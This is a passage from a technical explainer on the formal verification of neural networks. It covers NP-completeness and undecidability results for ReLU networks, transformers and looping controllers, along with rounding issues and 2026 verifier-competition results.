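To be NP-complete, the problem must also be in NP. Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) found a gap in their argument. The obvious evidence for a "yes" answer is an input that produces the required output, but inputs are real numbers, and writing one down might take infinitely many digits. Using the on-or-off state of every ReLU as the evidence closes the gap, because fixing these states makes the network affine, and a linear program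 can then determine whether a suitable input exists. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), directly proves the missing limit on the size of the numbers and shows that the problem stays NP-hard when every activation function is a ReLU.

NP-completeness is a poor guide to how long a particular problem will take to solve. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 problems, even though each problem can have up to 2^100 (about 10^30) possible assignments.

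### What current tools can solve

The tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues write that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found an input that violated it.

Tools can also handle much larger networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These included all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million trained constants, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the VGG-16 problems only concern small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel, so solving them doesn't give every output VGG-16 can produce. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the allowed inputs needs no split, so a huge network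 can be easy to verify if few of its ReLUs can switch.

Another set of problems in the competition shows that difficulty depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. These problems use Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more ReLUs that can switch. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) is simply z. A network can also compute z as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which adds two ReLUs that both switch at z = 2.

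Current tools still fail to settle some questions about fairly small image classifiers, even ones trained to be easier to verify. On six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. The competition used a sample of 60 questions, deliberately weighted towards hard ones, and the best tool solved 38.

The programs can also contain mistakes, even if their algorithms are exact. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One was α,β-CROWN, which failed on a problem from a set that tests tools with hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such failures, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

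### Tropical polyhedra

Ordinary polyhedra represent affine layers exactly but have to be split at each ReLU that can switch. Goubault and colleagues instead used *tropical polyhedra*, which represent a ReLU exactly without a split but generally only approximate affine layers. These are sets described by affine inequalities in *tropical arithmetic*, where "adding" two numbers means taking the larger one and "multiplying" them means adding them in the usual sense. ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0, so it is the tropical sum of x and 0.

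Tropical polyhedra lose precision at the affine layers. In tropical arithmetic, x₁ + x₂ is a product of two unknowns, so ordinary affine functions are generally not tropically affine and must be approximated. In the two-input example, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs, the true output set has an edge along the line y₁ + y₂ = 2, which a tropical polyhedron can't have. The approximation contains every point with y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between y₁ and 3, an area of 2.5, while the true area is 1. Dividing the range of one input in half reduces the approximation's area to 1.5, and dividing the range further reduces the area to 1.25.

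The rough version is still precise enough to prove that y₂ is never less than y₁. Goubault and colleagues also use it to prove that y₁ stays below 0.5 whenever x₁ is between −0.25 and 0.25. No single ordinary polyhedron covering all the inputs can prove this, but interval arithmetic can if the analysis restricts x₁ to this range from the start, because x₁ − x₂ − 1 is then at most 0.25.

### Smooth activations

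Many networks use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A sigmoid is curved, so no finite number of affine pieces can represent it exactly. It isn't known whether verification is decidable for such networks. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. He also asked whether such an algorithm exists when the statements can include the exponential function, which is still an open question. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that one does exist if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true. In 2023, Omri Isac and colleagues proved that, for certain smooth activations, the question of whether network verification is decidable is equivalent to Tarski's question.

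The uncertainty concerns borderline cases. Suppose the largest output of a network is exactly 1. An analysis can divide the inputs into smaller and smaller boxes, bound the output on each, and eventually prove that the output stays below 1.001. But it may never determine whether the output can reach 1. Most practical questions leave some margin, and tools often do well on them. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 problems about networks for managing power grids. These problems include sigmoids and trigonometric functions, which help to check the physical constraints.

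### Real numbers and rounded ones

Exact results for ReLU networks usually assume real arithmetic, and rounding can break them even for f. In real arithmetic, f(x) is never more than 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, whole numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart, so if x is 16,777,218, the computer rounds x − 1 to 16,777,216 and f returns 2. The digit classifier that Murray altered failed for the same reason. For inputs between −1 and 2, f stays within its exact range even with rounding.

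One way to account for rounding errors is to prove a slightly stricter bound than necessary. If rounding can change an output by at most 0.001, a proof that the output stays below 0.999 in exact arithmetic guarantees that the rounded output stays below 1. This works well for networks whose numbers are moderate in size, but it first requires a limit on the rounding error that holds for every order in which the software might add the numbers. For Murray's altered network this limit would be large, and the proof would rightly fail.

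An analysis can also account for rounding by widening its bounds at every step. According to its developers, PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. The result then covers the network as it actually runs, but it over-approximates the set of possible outputs.

Some networks avoid rounding errors by computing with small whole numbers, which a computer can add and multiply exactly. An exact analysis can then follow the same arithmetic as the hardware. But Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić showed in 2021 that verifying such networks bit by bit can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Researchers believe that this is harder than NP, so removing the rounding can make verification harder.

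Rounding matters more when a tool reports that no input produces a forbidden output than when it reports that one does, because anyone can check the second result by running the network on that input. The 2026 competition checked such inputs with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the stated limits, so in principle two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The new rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against a tool that found no such input.

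No single run of the network can confirm that a forbidden output is impossible, and the verifier may make rounding errors. Reluplex, like most of its successors, uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploited rounding inside a supposedly complete mixed-integer verifier. The verifier certified images as safe even though small changes could make the network misclassify them. One remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a small separate program can check in exact arithmetic, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. Such a proof would rule out errors by the verifier, but if it is about real numbers, it would not cover the network's own rounding.

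## Can a transformer be analysed exactly for inputs of every length?

For a text of 100 tokens, a transformer unrolls into a finite graph whose operations, shapes and dependencies a compiler can list exactly. There are also finitely many texts of that length, so questions about outputs have exact answers in principle. If the text can have any length, a single analysis must cover infinitely many graphs. Whether the outputs can still be analysed exactly then depends on seemingly minor modelling choices, such as how many bits each number has and how attention handles tied scores.

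### Does the model accept any text?

Most theoretical results concern *encoders*, transformers that read a whole text once and, here, answer yes or no. Language models also generate text, repeating the computation for every new token, which makes them harder to analyse. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the *satisfiability problem*, deciding whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. Verification tasks usually involve solving this problem. For example, verifying that an encoder accepts a configuration file only if a value follows every key requires determining whether it accepts any file in which a key has no value.

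If the encoder accepts some text, a program can eventually find it by running the encoder on every text of one token, then every text of two tokens, and so on. If the encoder accepts none, this search runs forever, so an exact method needs some way to determine when it can stop.

### An encoder that checks tilings

For one kind of transformer encoder that theorists often study, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that no algorithm can analyse every such encoder exactly for inputs of every length. In these encoders, the vector for position i contains i and the sum 0 + 1 + ... + i. Attention uses *hardmax*, which divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. A small ReLU network can process each score before hardmax is applied.

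The proof uses a puzzle with a finite set of tiles and rules for which tiles may be side by side or one below the other. The tiles form a triangle, with one in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The puzzle has a solution if a triangle of any size obeys the rules, begins with a given tile and ends with another. Each row can represent a computer's memory, and the rules can force it to show the memory one step after the row above. The triangle has enough room for this because a program can use only one new memory cell per step. Any program can therefore be turned into a puzzle that has a solution if and only if the program halts, so no algorithm can determine for every puzzle whether it has a solution.

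To present a triangle to an encoder, one writes its rows one after another as a text. The tiles then have these positions:

```
row 0:   0
row 1:   1  2
row 2:   3  4  5
row 3:   6  7  8  9
```

The rows start at positions 0, 1, 3 and 6, which are the sums stored in the position vectors. The encoder's first two layers use these sums to work out each tile's row and column. For example, the tile at position 4 is in row 2, its right-hand neighbour is at position 5, and the tile below it is at position 7. The tile below one in row r comes r + 1 positions later. An attention head can find position 7 by giving each position j the score −|j − 7|, which is highest when j is 7.

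The third layer uses three heads to find each tile's predecessor, its successor and the tile below, and a ReLU network checks the rules. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position. This encoder accepts exactly the solutions of the puzzle, so an algorithm that decides satisfiability for every encoder could also decide whether any given puzzle has a solution.

The problem remains undecidable at *logarithmic precision*, where the number of bits used to store each number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. No number in the construction grows faster than a fixed power of the length, so logarithmic precision can store them all without rounding. For example, the largest sum in a text of a million tokens is about 5 × 10^11, which fits in 39 bits.

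### Multiplying by averaging

Real transformers use softmax, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether their result holds for it. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable even for softmax encoders with two attention layers and no position information, in which every token attends to the whole text. Such an encoder can detect only how often each token occurs, not the order of the tokens, but it can use these counts to test polynomial equations.

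Suppose an encoder should accept a text if x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's and y the number of b's. The text `aaabb` plus an end marker has six tokens. Each position starts with u = 1 if its token is an a and u = 0 otherwise. If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight, so the first layer computes the average of u, which is 3/6. A ReLU network then computes ReLU(3/6 − (1 − u)), which is 3/6 at each a and 0 elsewhere. The second layer averages these values to get 9/36, which is x² divided by the square of the number of tokens.

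The same steps give 4/36 for the b's and 1/36 for the end marker, which occurs once. Since 9 = 2 × 4 + 1, the encoder accepts. The encoder accepts some text if and only if the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation. Two layers are enough because any such equation can be rewritten as a system of equations whose terms each multiply at most two unknowns. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also show that one layer is not enough.

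This construction needs precision that grows with the length of the text. If the two sides of the equation differ by 1, the averages differ by 1/36 in a text of six tokens and by 10^−12 in a text of a million. Logarithmic precision can represent such differences, but a fixed number of bits can't once the text is long enough.

### Limits on length or precision

If the text can have at most n tokens, satisfiability is decidable for every encoder that a computer can run, because a program can try every such text and then stop. How hard the problem is depends on whether its size is measured by the value of n or by the number of digits needed to write n. A limit of 1,000 takes four digits to write, but the evidence for a "yes" answer is an accepted text, which may have 1,000 tokens.

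If the limit of 1,000 tokens is written in tally marks, it takes up 1,000 symbols, and the evidence is about as long as the question. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is then NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks. If the limit is written as a four-digit number, the evidence can be exponentially longer than the question, and the problem is *NEXPTIME-complete*. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence and the time needed to check it may grow exponentially. Both results hold for any class of encoders that includes the tiling checkers. The way the limit is written doesn't affect how long it takes to try all texts of up to 1,000 tokens.

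Satisfiability is also decidable without a length limit if every number has a fixed number of bits. Suppose that the position vectors repeat after a fixed period and every token attends to the whole text. If the encoder accepts some text, it also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, including the period and the number of bits. A longer text contains stretches that don't affect the rounded result, and cutting out a stretch whose length is a multiple of the period leaves the position vectors of all later tokens unchanged. A program therefore only needs to search texts up to this exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

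The problem is still decidable with other position vectors, because a position stored in a fixed number of bits must eventually repeat or stop changing. For example, an 8-bit counter that has reached 255 either returns to 0 or stays at 255. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that this version of the problem is NEXPTIME-hard.

### Attention to a single position

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies *unique hard attention*, in which each position receives the vector of the single position with the highest score. If several positions tie, the layer always takes the leftmost or always the rightmost. A *mask* may restrict the choice to earlier positions or to later ones, and the model has no other position information. Copying one vector, unlike averaging many, doesn't produce fractions that depend on the text's length, so a given model needs at most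 a fixed number of bits for any text.

For these transformers, the *emptiness* problem, whether a model accepts no text at all, is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete. So is the *equivalence* problem, whether two models accept exactly the same texts, which an engineer might want to check after compressing a model.

The difficulty comes from the ability to count. In an example by Bergsträßer and colleagues, the model accepts only texts such as

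```
0000a#0001b#0010a#0011b# ... #1111b#
```

Each of the 16 blocks contains a four-bit number, a letter and a separator. The numbers must run from 0 to 15 in order, and the letters in neighbouring blocks must form one of the pairs ab, ba, bc or cb. To check the numbers, the model first copies each block's four bits to that block's separator. Each separator then attends to the previous separator. All earlier separators have the same score, so a layer that breaks ties by choosing the rightmost position selects the nearest one.

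Both numbers are now available at one position, and ReLUs can check that the second is one more than the first. This is true if one bit changes from 0 to 1, all bits to its right change from 1 to 0, and all bits to its left stay the same. For example, from 0011 to 0100, the second bit changes to 1, the last two change to 0, and the first stays the same. The model also checks that the first number in the sequence is 0000 and the last is 1111.

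Every accepted text has 16 × 6 = 96 symbols. With 20 bits instead of four, each accepted text would have 2^20 × 22 symbols, or about 23 million, although the model would need only a few more components for each extra bit.

An extension of this idea makes the shortest accepted text doubly exponentially long. The N-bit counter restarts at zero whenever it reaches its maximum, so each pass forms a row of 2^N cells, and the counter gives each cell's column. To find the cell directly above, the transformer scores each earlier separator by the number of counter bits that match those of the current separator. Cells in the same column score highest, and breaking ties to the right selects the one in the previous row.

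The model can therefore check a computation row by row, as in the triangle, but the computation has a memory of 2^N cells. Counting in binary through every value that memory can hold takes at least 2^(2^N) steps, and the text needs one row per step. Ignoring some encoding details, a ten-bit column counter gives rows of 1,024 cells, and the shortest accepted text has about 2^1024, or 10^308, rows. The problem is still decidable because the rows have a fixed width, unlike the triangle's rows, which keep growing.

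These texts also show how compact transformers can be. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and has finitely many states. If it accepts a text with more symbols than it has states, it must visit some state twice, so it would also accept the text without the symbols read between those visits. An automaton for the texts above therefore needs at least about as many states as the shortest text has symbols, which makes it doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. A recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits has at most 2^(kD) states, so it must be exponentially larger than the transformer. Checking whether an automaton accepts at least one text takes little time relative to its size, but here the automaton would be too large to write down.

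### Why the answers differ

| Attention | Position information | Precision | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax | Position and sums | Logarithmic or unlimited | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers | None | Logarithmic or unlimited | Undecidable |
| Softmax or hardmax | Periodic, no masks | Fixed | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Unique hard attention | Masks only | Fixed or unlimited | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |

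When attention averages, it can record exact counts only if the number of bits of precision grows with the length of the text. Unlimited precision does not give unique hard attention this ability.

Without masks, and with periodic positions, two equal tokens a whole number of periods apart have the same vector in every layer, so only the number of such tokens affects the result. A mask makes their order matter too, because attention can then pick out the nearest earlier separator at any distance. But if every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the left, attention from a separator goes to the first match in the text instead of the most recent one. The transformer then can't compare neighbouring rows, and Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the complexity of the emptiness problem drops to NEXPTIME.

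The same choices affect what transformers can compute. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), transformers with unique hard attention can't determine whether a text contains an even number of a's, but softmax transformers can if their position vectors grow fast enough.

### What this means for one trained model

Like Rice's theorem, these undecidability results don't rule out proving facts about a particular transformer. The hardness proofs rely on weights chosen by hand to check tilings or run enormous counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that the evidence on whether training produces such compact models is mixed. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters and may be easier to verify. They also leave open whether softmax transformers with fixed precision are as compact as those with unique hard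 attention.

Real models use fixed precision and usually have a maximum text length, so questions about their outputs are decidable. But checking every text is infeasible: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 texts of the maximum length. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that the tools that verify feedforward networks still largely cannot handle transformers.

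### Small models and finite sets of inputs

Researchers have obtained exact results for small transformers by limiting the inputs. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied transformers designed so that software can convert them into readable Python code after training. One had to replace each number in a list with its count, so that [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. It was correct on every sampled test, but a solver found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The code counted the 4s correctly but returned six, because the model had no output for seven, which was never an answer in the training examples.

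Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 lists of one to seven numbers drawn from six values. It failed on 42 of them. A test of 1,000 lists drawn at random from this set would miss all 42 failures about 88% of the time. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered every list correctly. This result is exact for lists of up to seven numbers but doesn't establish whether the models are correct on lists of eight.

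In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) first verified small circuits (parts of a network that perform one task) in a transformer with about 8,000 trained constants. One circuit chose the closing quotation mark that matched the opening one, a task with only 128 possible inputs. Before a solver could handle a larger model, the size of the early language model GPT-2, Somani had to replace softmax with a piecewise affine function and remove a normalisation step that involves division and square roots. Somani then replaced the attention step in the quotation circuit with a short program of fixed rules, which removed the products of queries and keys.

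The solver verified this circuit on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Running the circuit on each prompt would also have shown which quotation mark it chose. The proof also shows that the choice stays the same even if each entry of the circuit's final vector changes by up to 0.01, a range that contains infinitely many vectors. But the verified circuit belongs to a model rebuilt for the purpose, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts.

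Other methods give guarantees without checking each input. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes *compact proofs*, which guarantee a minimum level of performance over all of a small model's inputs. Running the model on every input would give its exact accuracy. A compact proof takes less computation because it uses an explanation of how the model works, but the accuracy it guarantees may be lower than the true accuracy. Researchers have written compact proofs by hand for transformers that find the largest of several numbers or do modular addition. The need to write them by hand is the main obstacle to using them on larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies facts about attention, such as which tokens receive the most weight, for a bounded set of inputs around one example.

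### One proof for every length

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs for texts of every length. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language designed to express what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add and compare such counts. For example, a program can recognise balanced brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the final counts are equal.

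Jiang and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, with one symbol per cycle, and pass them to the verification tool Kind2. Such tools can use induction to prove properties for inputs of every length. Suppose one program keeps separate counts of opening and closing brackets, and another keeps only their difference. Before the first symbol, the difference is 0 in both programs. Each opening bracket raises it by 1 in both and each closing bracket lowers it by 1, so it remains equal after any number of symbols. If both programs apply the same tests to the difference, they accept the same texts, and this short proof covers the infinitely many graphs for inputs of different lengths.

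The researchers tested this on 18 simple languages by searching for a smaller program equivalent to a given one. For 15 of them, the search found a program that Kind2 proved equivalent within the 300-second limit. The proofs took 10 to 91 seconds in total per language. The general problem is undecidable for C-RASP too, so no tool can settle every case.

These proofs concern C-RASP programs, not trained weights, and Jiang and colleagues know of no method for extracting a C-RASP program from a trained transformer. C-RASP may also be unable to express some learned behaviour. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a text is at most the square of the number of a's. The best model was right on about 99% of test texts of up to 500 tokens and 94% of longer ones. No C-RASP program computes this rule for texts of every length, because C-RASP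 can compare only sums and fixed multiples of token counts.

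## Why does running a network in a loop make exact analysis impossible in general?

A language model runs once for every new token, and each run reads what the earlier runs wrote. Controllers also run in loops. For example, a network in a car's cruise control reads the speed and the distance to the car ahead, sets the acceleration, and reads both again a moment later. If a ReLU network runs for a fixed number of rounds, its possible outputs can be computed exactly. But no algorithm can always decide whether a looping ReLU network will *ever* reach a given state, because such a network can work as a general-purpose computer.

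*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this using the *two-counter machine*, a very simple kind of computer. A ReLU network can carry out one step of any such machine, so a network in a loop can carry out a whole run.

### Two counters are enough for any program

A two-counter machine runs a program, which is a list of numbered lines with one instruction each. It stores the current line number p and two non-negative whole-number counters, c₀ and c₁. All three values start at zero.

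| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| INC(i) | Adds 1 to counter i and goes to the next line |
| DEC(i) | Subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0, and goes to the next line |
| JZ(i, n) | Goes to line n if counter i is 0, and otherwise to the next line |
| STOP | Ends the run (always the last line) |

The following two programs differ in one digit.

```
Program A          Program B
0: INC(0)          0: INC(0)
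1: JZ(0, 0)        1: JZ(1, 0)
2: STOP            2: STOP
```

We write the state as (p, c₀, c₁). Program A goes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 0) and stops. Program B tests the other counter, which is always 0, so it keeps returning to line 0. Its states are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and so on without end.

Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters can replace a computer's memory. One counter can hold several numbers a, b and c as the product 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. To add 1 to a, the program doubles this counter by repeatedly subtracting 1 from it and adding 2 to the other counter. To test whether b is 0, it checks whether the product is divisible by 3. The numbers become enormous and the program very slow, but it still stops if and only if the original program does. The halting problem is therefore undecidable for two-counter machines too.

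### One step as a ReLU network

The network receives p, c₀ and c₁ and must return their next values. It first has to find out which line is current. For whole numbers p and m, the expression

```
ReLU(p - m + 1) - 2*ReLU(p - m) + ReLU(p - m - 1)
```

is 1 if p = m and 0 otherwise. If p = m, it is 1 − 0 + 0. If p is one higher than m, it is 2 − 2 + 0, and if p is two higher, it is 3 − 4 + 1. If p is lower than m, all three ReLUs are off.

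Let a be the value of this expression for a particular line. If the line contains INC(0), the network adds a to c₀. If it contains DEC(0), the network replaces c₀ with ReLU(c₀ − a). When the line is current, this is ReLU(c₀ − 1), which subtracts 1 but never goes below 0, and otherwise it leaves c₀ unchanged. For a jump that tests c₀, the network computes ReLU(a − c₀), which is 1 only if the line is current and c₀ is 0. With a₀ and a₁ for lines 0 and 1, program A becomes

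```
new p  = p + a0 + a1 - 2*ReLU(a1 - c0)
new c0 = c0 + a0
new c1 = c1
```

In the first round, a₀ is 1 and a₁ is 0, so the state changes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). In the second round, a₁ is 1 and ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, so p rises to 2. From then on, both tests give 0 and the state stays the same. Program B has c₁ instead of c₀ in its last ReLU. At (1, 1, 0), that term is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so the next line is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

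Schilling and Zimmermann instead use a small network for each instruction, but their looping network also reaches the line number of STOP if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether a looping network reaches a given state would therefore solve the halting problem.

The networks in the proof are simple, with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The loop starts from a single known state, and the system that the network controls only passes the network's output back as its next input. One hidden layer is also enough if the number of inputs can grow with the program. For this version, Schilling and Zimmermann place the six layers side by side and compute one layer per round, so a step of the machine takes seven rounds. A 1 cycles through seven additional values to mark the rounds in which a step is complete.

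### Recurrent networks

Similar results about recurrent networks date from the 1990s. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that these networks can simulate every *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A single network of about 1,000 neurons can run any program, and Piotr Indyk later reduced this number to 25.

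Siegelmann and Sontag's activation function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, so no neuron can hold a large number. The network instead stores its memory in the digits of fractions. In base 4, for example, it can store a list of bits by writing the digit 3 for each 1 and 1 for each 0. The list "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the first bit, the network computes 4x − 2, which is 1.25 here, and the activation function reduces this to 1. To remove the bit, it computes 4x − 3, which leaves 1/4, the code for the list "0". So limiting the size of the numbers doesn't make the loop easier to analyse if they can have any number of digits.

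Hyötyniemi (1996), in *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a construction that uses ReLUs and also simulates counters. Schilling and Zimmermann acknowledge this and say their own version is mainly of pedagogical value.

### Finding danger and confirming safety

Suppose a loop replaces x with x/2 + 1 in each round, and x starts somewhere between 0 and 1. After one round x lies between 1 and 1.5, after two rounds it lies between 1.5 and 1.75, and after k rounds its highest possible value is 2 − 1/2^k. If values of 1.9 or more are dangerous, an analysis that computes these ranges round by round finds a dangerous value in the fourth round, when x can be as high as 1.9375. If only values of 2 or more are dangerous, the analysis never ends, because no round reaches them.

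A question is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Schilling and Zimmermann prove that "can this loop reach a bad state?" is semi-decidable for a large class of systems, including those that switch between several affine rules, such as models of adaptive cruise control. They represent both the network and the system it controls as automata that read numbers digit by digit. The algorithm computes exactly which states are possible after each round in turn, and stops when one of them is bad.

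No other algorithm can eventually confirm every safe loop. If one could, a computer could run both algorithms side by side, one of them would always finish, and the problem would be decidable. However, a particular safe loop may have a short proof. In the example, if x is below 2, then x/2 + 1 is also below 2, so x stays below 2 forever. An *invariant* is a statement, like "x < 2", that is true at the start and that every round preserves.

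### Every equation that holds in an affine loop

Algorithms can find all the invariants of certain kinds if every assignment is affine and the analysis treats every branch as a free choice. For example, suppose a program counts its attempts n, successes s and failures f. Each round adds 1 to n and 1 to either s or f, and the analysis ignores the test that determines which.

The analysis starts with (n, s, f) = (0, 0, 0). The two branches lead from there to (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the plane through these three points has the equation n = s + f. Another round leads to (2, 2, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2), which are already in the plane. If an affine assignment sends three points of a plane that don't lie on one line to points in the same plane, it sends every point of the plane to a point in it. The equation therefore holds after any number of rounds, and every other affine equation that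 always holds is a multiple of it. The method always finishes because each point outside the current line or plane adds a dimension, and there can't be more dimensions than variables.

According to Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018), in *Polynomial Invariants for Affine Programs*, Michael Karr published the first algorithm that finds all affine equations in 1976, and Markus Müller-Olm and Helmut Seidl later made it more efficient. Hrushovski and colleagues themselves found an algorithm for all polynomial equations, which can also contain products such as xy. They illustrate it with this loop:

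```
x = 3;  y = 2
while 2y - x >= -2
    x, y = 10x - 8y, 6x - 4y
```

The loop goes through (3, 2), (14, 10) and (60, 44). These points aren't on one line, so no affine equation relates x and y. But x − y = (3x − 4y)² holds at every step. For these points, it gives 1 = 1², 4 = 2² and 16 = 4². With t = 3x − 4y, the equation implies 2y − x = 2t² − t, which is never below −1/8. The loop condition therefore always holds, and the loop runs forever.

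The same approach works for program B. Nothing in it changes c₁, so c₁ = 0 holds at every line, even if we assume the jump could go either way. We can then use this fact to evaluate the test, which shows that the program always jumps back and never stops.

These algorithms find every equation of the relevant kind, but not the exact set of states the program can reach. Hrushovski and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always decide whether an affine program can reach a particular state, even when every branch is a free choice. The analysis may also miss equations that hold only because of a test it leaves out.

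Including the tests makes the problem undecidable. Müller-Olm and Seidl proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a given affine equation holds in a program that can require two values to be equal before it continues. Such a program can simulate a two-counter machine. It can test directly whether a counter is 0. To check that a counter is above 0, it can count up from 1, stop at a freely chosen point, and continue only if the number it reached equals the counter. The equation 0 = 1 then holds at STOP if and only if the machine never reaches STOP.

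Loops that multiply variables are also harder to analyse. *Strong Invariants Are Hard* (2023) shows that finding all polynomial equations that always hold between the variables of such a loop, even one without branches, is at least as hard as the Skolem problem. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a sequence in which each term is a fixed affine combination of earlier terms, like the Fibonacci numbers, ever contains a zero. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide this.

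### A limit on the number of rounds

Limiting the number of rounds makes a loop's behaviour decidable. With a limit of 1,000 rounds, the loop becomes a finite graph of 1,000 copies of the network, each feeding the next. The exact methods for ReLU networks still apply to this graph in principle, but they may be far too slow, because a network with six hidden layers produces a graph with at least 6,000.

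The result covers every run only if the software enforces the limit; otherwise it covers just the first 1,000 rounds. No formula can give the number of rounds to check before concluding that a loop will never stop, because running a program for that long would solve the halting problem. Even tiny programs can run for a long time before they stop. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that 47,176,870 steps is the longest that any Turing machine with five states and two symbols can run from an empty memory and still stop.

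### A finite number of states

The other way is to limit the memory. A recurrent network that stores 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits of memory, and so 2^65,536 possible states, or about 10^19,728. Because its memory is finite, it must eventually enter a cycle if it receives no new inputs. A program can detect the cycle without storing all the states by running two copies of the network, one twice as fast as the other, until their states match.

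This might take too long to be practical. If each state led to a randomly chosen next state, the first repetition would typically come after about 10^9,864 rounds, roughly the square root of the number of states. A trained network may settle into a cycle much sooner, but the size of its memory doesn't guarantee this.

Fixed precision can also change the answer. In exact arithmetic, a loop that starts with x at 1 and repeatedly replaces x with x/2 + 1 never reaches 2. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, x reaches the largest number below 2 after 23 rounds, and the next result rounds up to 2. In the same arithmetic, Program B's counter stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 gives a result that rounds back to the same number. After about 33.6 million rounds, the network alternates between two states.

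### Text generation

A language model with fixed precision and a fixed *context window* (the number of tokens it can read at once) also has finitely many states. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that such a model is equivalent to a finite automaton if it chooses its tokens deterministically. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096 give about 10^19,247 possible full windows. If the model always picks the most likely token, the text must eventually end or repeat itself forever.

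A language model ends a text by producing an end token, so its trained constants determine when it stops. Most systems pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, which makes it easier to prove that the text will end. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives the end token a positive probability in every possible window. There are finitely many possible windows, so these probabilities have a minimum, q. The chance that the text continues for n more tokens is at most (1 − q)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The text therefore ends with probability 1, although q may be so small that this guarantee has no practical value.

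Even this guarantee fails if the software discards unlikely tokens before choosing, as many systems do, because it may discard the end token every time. A maximum length is a much simpler guarantee that generation stops. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) says that generation typically continues until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

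### When the text is longer than the window

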